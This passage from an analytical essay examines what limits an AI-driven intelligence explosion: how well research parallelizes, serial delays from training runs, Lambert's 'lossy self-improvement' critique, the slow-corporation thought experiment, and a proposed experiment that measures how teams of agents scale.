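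A codebase that gets harder to work on has the same effect in this equation as a slowly rising P. Under COCOMO II's nominal effort scaling, if code size grows in step with software quality, useful labour grows as A^0.9, equivalent to a p of 0.9. The growing effort of software development would therefore be one of several things holding p down.

We can learn little about p from historical data. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held research back more than any difficulty in using them, so past growth mostly reflects periods when p didn't matter. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research inputs grew, we could rule out an explosion in his model too. Since they seem to have improved faster, whether an explosion happens depends on p, which nobody has measured.

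The limit may also set in gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggested that a growing population of AI researchers might take on the most divisible tasks first. Each further group would then add less than the one before, and λ would fall as the workforce grew.

### Experiments that have to wait

Trammell separates coordination from serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Researchers coordinate when they avoid duplicate plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Better organisation can help with this, but it can't shorten a three-month training run. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment.

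Suppose a company spends nine months finding improvements and then three months training a model that includes them. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9, and progress is 3.1 times as fast. If AI makes the research a hundred times as fast, the cycle takes 3.09 months. Because training still takes three months, progress can't reach four times its old pace, however fast the research gets.

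But this assumes that the agents stop work during the training run. If they keep working at ten times the old speed, they can do 30 months' worth of today's research in the three months the run takes, and the next model then includes all of those improvements. Progress is about 13 times as fast as before, because the company used to do only nine months of research a year. A long training run therefore caps progress only if the next ideas depend on its result, as some do, for example, when a flaw appears only in a full-sized model.

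Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, analysed an intermediate case in which agents work throughout the delay but an improvement enlarges the workforce only after a fixed time. They proved that any such delay, however short, rules out infinite progress in finite time. Growth still accelerates if r is above 1. With the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use and a delay of three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. For example, software 100 times as good as at the start would be 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months.

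The delay matters more at the beginning. If software had been improving steadily before automation, solving the same equation numerically gives roughly three years until the pace is tenfold, compared with 17 months without the delay. The delay has much less effect on when software becomes 370 times as efficient, which takes about two years instead of 17 months. These figures rely on a λ of 1.40, which is hard to believe, but they suggest that three-month runs would delay an explosion by months or a few years rather than prevent it.

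Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training delay progress. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their feedback loops take, especially for a model's main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026). He accepts that AI will become central to AI research, but expects duplication and friction to use up more and more of the gains as companies add agents and chips. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

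Lambert's forecast is harder to check than his reasons for it, because the shape of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, a steady rise of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index looks linear, but if each point corresponds to about 15% more software efficiency, it amounts to a sevenfold improvement every year.

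One reason parallel research is limited is that similar models sample similar ideas, so it would be nearly impossible to use 10,000 AI workers on one problem. There is good evidence that the ideas are similar. In Anthropic's tests, more than half of the agents that were free to build anything chose one of two projects. Trammell also considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with Einstein and Bohr.

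OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and steered groups of them towards different approaches. Steering agents like this makes simple duplication fairly easy to reduce. If 1,000 agents each choose at random among 1,000 equally attractive directions, they cover about 632 of them, but a lead agent can get all 1,000 covered by assigning one to each agent. It is harder to cover a direction that no copy of the model would think of, because adding more copies doesn't help.

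Lambert also argues that people can't direct so many agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 to 400 tasks a day. Agents now do much of the work of dividing up tasks themselves. One lead agent divided the Fermat proof among 999 helpers, and Cursor's planners created tasks for hundreds of workers. Lambert expected AI models to have the same difficulty as people, though, and it may already affect research. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents did in August 2026. Research goals like "build a better model" also don't break down the way a theorem breaks down into smaller statements.

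Agents may also be limited to automating narrow research, such as lowering a single error score. Lambert thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training a model lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving those gains without making the model worse at other things. His view is consistent with the difficulty of combining many changes in one model, although agents in the NanoGPT speedrun lost little by failing to remove unnecessary additions.

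Lambert's most general argument is the complexity brake, which he takes from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The passage Lambert quotes supports this with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is weak evidence, since patent counts don't measure the value of inventions, and technology has advanced enormously since 1900.

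Growth models also already include a brake of constant strength, represented by β. Allen's argument would add to them only if the difficulty of progress rose faster as AI systems became more complex. There is no sign of this in the NanoGPT speedrun, where progress slowed sharply in 2025 but recovered in 2026, although the program was very small.

The remaining friction Lambert identifies is company politics, since people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips. He doesn't think the effect is large, and it would probably slow research without slowing it further over time.

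### How AI could raise the limit

Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so a company doesn't have to train each new one. Trammell agrees that automation could therefore bring a large jump in how many researchers can work together. But a single jump raises P without changing p. If P rose a hundredfold, a workforce growing at the rate that Chan and colleagues' central values imply would catch up with it in about 16 months.

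AI can also improve the tools for coordinating agents, which would raise p. Cursor's first arrangement got no more done with 20 agents than with two or three, but a later one kept hundreds working. Anthropic went from dozens of agents on the Fermat proof in August 2026 to 1,000 in November. If "dozens" means 50, the team grew 20-fold in about three months, while software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months would improve by a factor of only 1.6. This gives some support to the view that P will keep up. However, Anthropic might have been able to run 1,000 agents earlier, and people designed most of the tools. A few quick improvements to a new technique are also weak evidence of a lasting trend.

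Better judgement about which ideas to test might replace additional agents. Suppose a project needs ten discoveries in order, each with five candidate ideas of which one works, and each test takes a week. One agent that tests the ideas in turn needs about 30 weeks on average. Five agents that test them all at once need ten weeks, and adding more agents doesn't help. One agent with perfect judgement also needs ten weeks, but runs a fifth as many tests as the five agents. To finish sooner, it would have to predict some results well enough to skip the tests.

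There is some evidence that AI can develop such judgement. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. But they report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's research, that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions how much gains in capability can achieve without gains in efficiency. In its model, the long-run strength of the feedback loop depends on the smaller of two rates, the rate at which better software adds effective computing power and the rate at which tasks that only people can do stop holding research back. AI systems that become more capable but no more efficient to run add no automated labour, so they can't sustain an explosion. This is a good objection to relying on wider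 automation alone, but it is less convincing against the idea that each AI researcher becomes wiser, because the model treats greater capability as a reduction in the tasks left to people. Ord, by contrast, argues that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, and may understate what is possible because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

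Finally, shorter training runs could replace long ones. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, and training more efficiently so that a model reaches a given ability sooner. Ord notes that some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software around it. He expects the gains from these loops to run out quickly if the underlying model never changes.

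### The slow corporation

It is hard to imagine what a vastly larger and faster workforce would achieve, so Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest imagining a much slower one. They compare three companies that use the same total amount of computing.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Working time | Quality of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
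| SlowCorp | 800 | One week | All at today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | One year | Like a leading AI company's |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp represents AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, so it would do its 50 years of work in one calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three of that speed. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

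Greenblatt and Lifland already assume that adding researchers brings poor returns. They treat a fivefold increase from 800 to 4,000 people as about as valuable as a fiftyfold increase from 4,000 to 200,000, which amounts to a parallel exponent of 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger. The extra workers in AutomatedCorp therefore account for only about a threefold gain, and the rest comes from speed and quality. A limit on how many researchers can work together would lower the estimate only a little.

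Steps that must happen one after another could be a much larger limit. The thought experiment excludes any advantage from having more time to run computations, so it leaves open whether long training runs would slow AutomatedCorp down. To researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, a three-month run would seem to take 12.5 years.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several other reasons why the two steps might differ. A week may be too short to get anything started, which would make SlowCorp look worse than its lack of labour justifies. They also assume that AI researchers will have enough variety in their ideas, which current models lack. Finally, companies presumably balance their spending on staff and chips, so a large cut in staff could hurt more than a large increase would help, just as a farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a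 hundred times as much on the same land. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much in AI, because the computing power used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless.

Critics replied that research may depend instead on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, a doubt that also applies to Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. He estimated that using about a thousandth of the training computation would set it back roughly four years of progress in algorithms, which a company moving 20 times as fast could make up in a few months. But some advances may be impossible to find in small models. Researchers could hardly have discovered how to train models to reason by experimenting on GPT-2, which was too weak to show any benefit.

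Another objection is that SlowCorp would fail mostly because today's methods don't suit it. It would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and no time for a normal training run. If AI research had developed under those conditions, people would have found faster ways to train and automated far more of their experiments. SlowCorp would then do better, and the gain expected from AutomatedCorp would shrink. This seems right, though nobody can say how much the gain would shrink. The thought experiment is useful for exposing inconsistent intuitions, but the figure of 20 rests on a guess about a hypothetical company.

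### An experiment on growing teams of agents

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before additional ones mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

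The experiment has to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. A team of 100 may gain less per agent than a team of ten only because it has already used up the easy improvements. One solution is to measure how long each team takes to reach the same result. Suppose 100 agents reach a given training time in a week. If ten agents need ten weeks, working in parallel loses no efficiency and λ is 1. If they need four weeks, λ is 0.6, and if they need only two, it is 0.3. Both teams have faced the same difficulty when they reach the same result, so β cancels out.

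Repeating the test with better tools would show how fast P rises.

| Result | Implication |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times the agents gives the same speedup at every size | The standard models hold up to the largest team tested |
| The gain fades at some size, but better tools raise that size as fast as the workforce grows | A full explosion is still possible |
| Tools raise it more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than new improvements get harder | An explosion would be slower |
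| Tools only keep up with the rising difficulty | Automation raises the pace once, and growth is then steady |

The speedrun would mainly test coordination, because its training runs now last seconds. A test of serial depth would need experiments that take weeks. The researchers would also have to decide whether to give larger teams more chips, because otherwise a shortage of computing power could look like a failure of coordination.

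Trammell's underlying paper also suggests an easier check, which is to see which past speedrun records depended on earlier ones. Researchers could have found independent improvements all at once, but would have had to find dependent ones in order. A large team could probably have tried Brunborg's lookup table years earlier, whereas the 30% speedup from a new PyTorch feature had to wait until PyTorch's developers released it.
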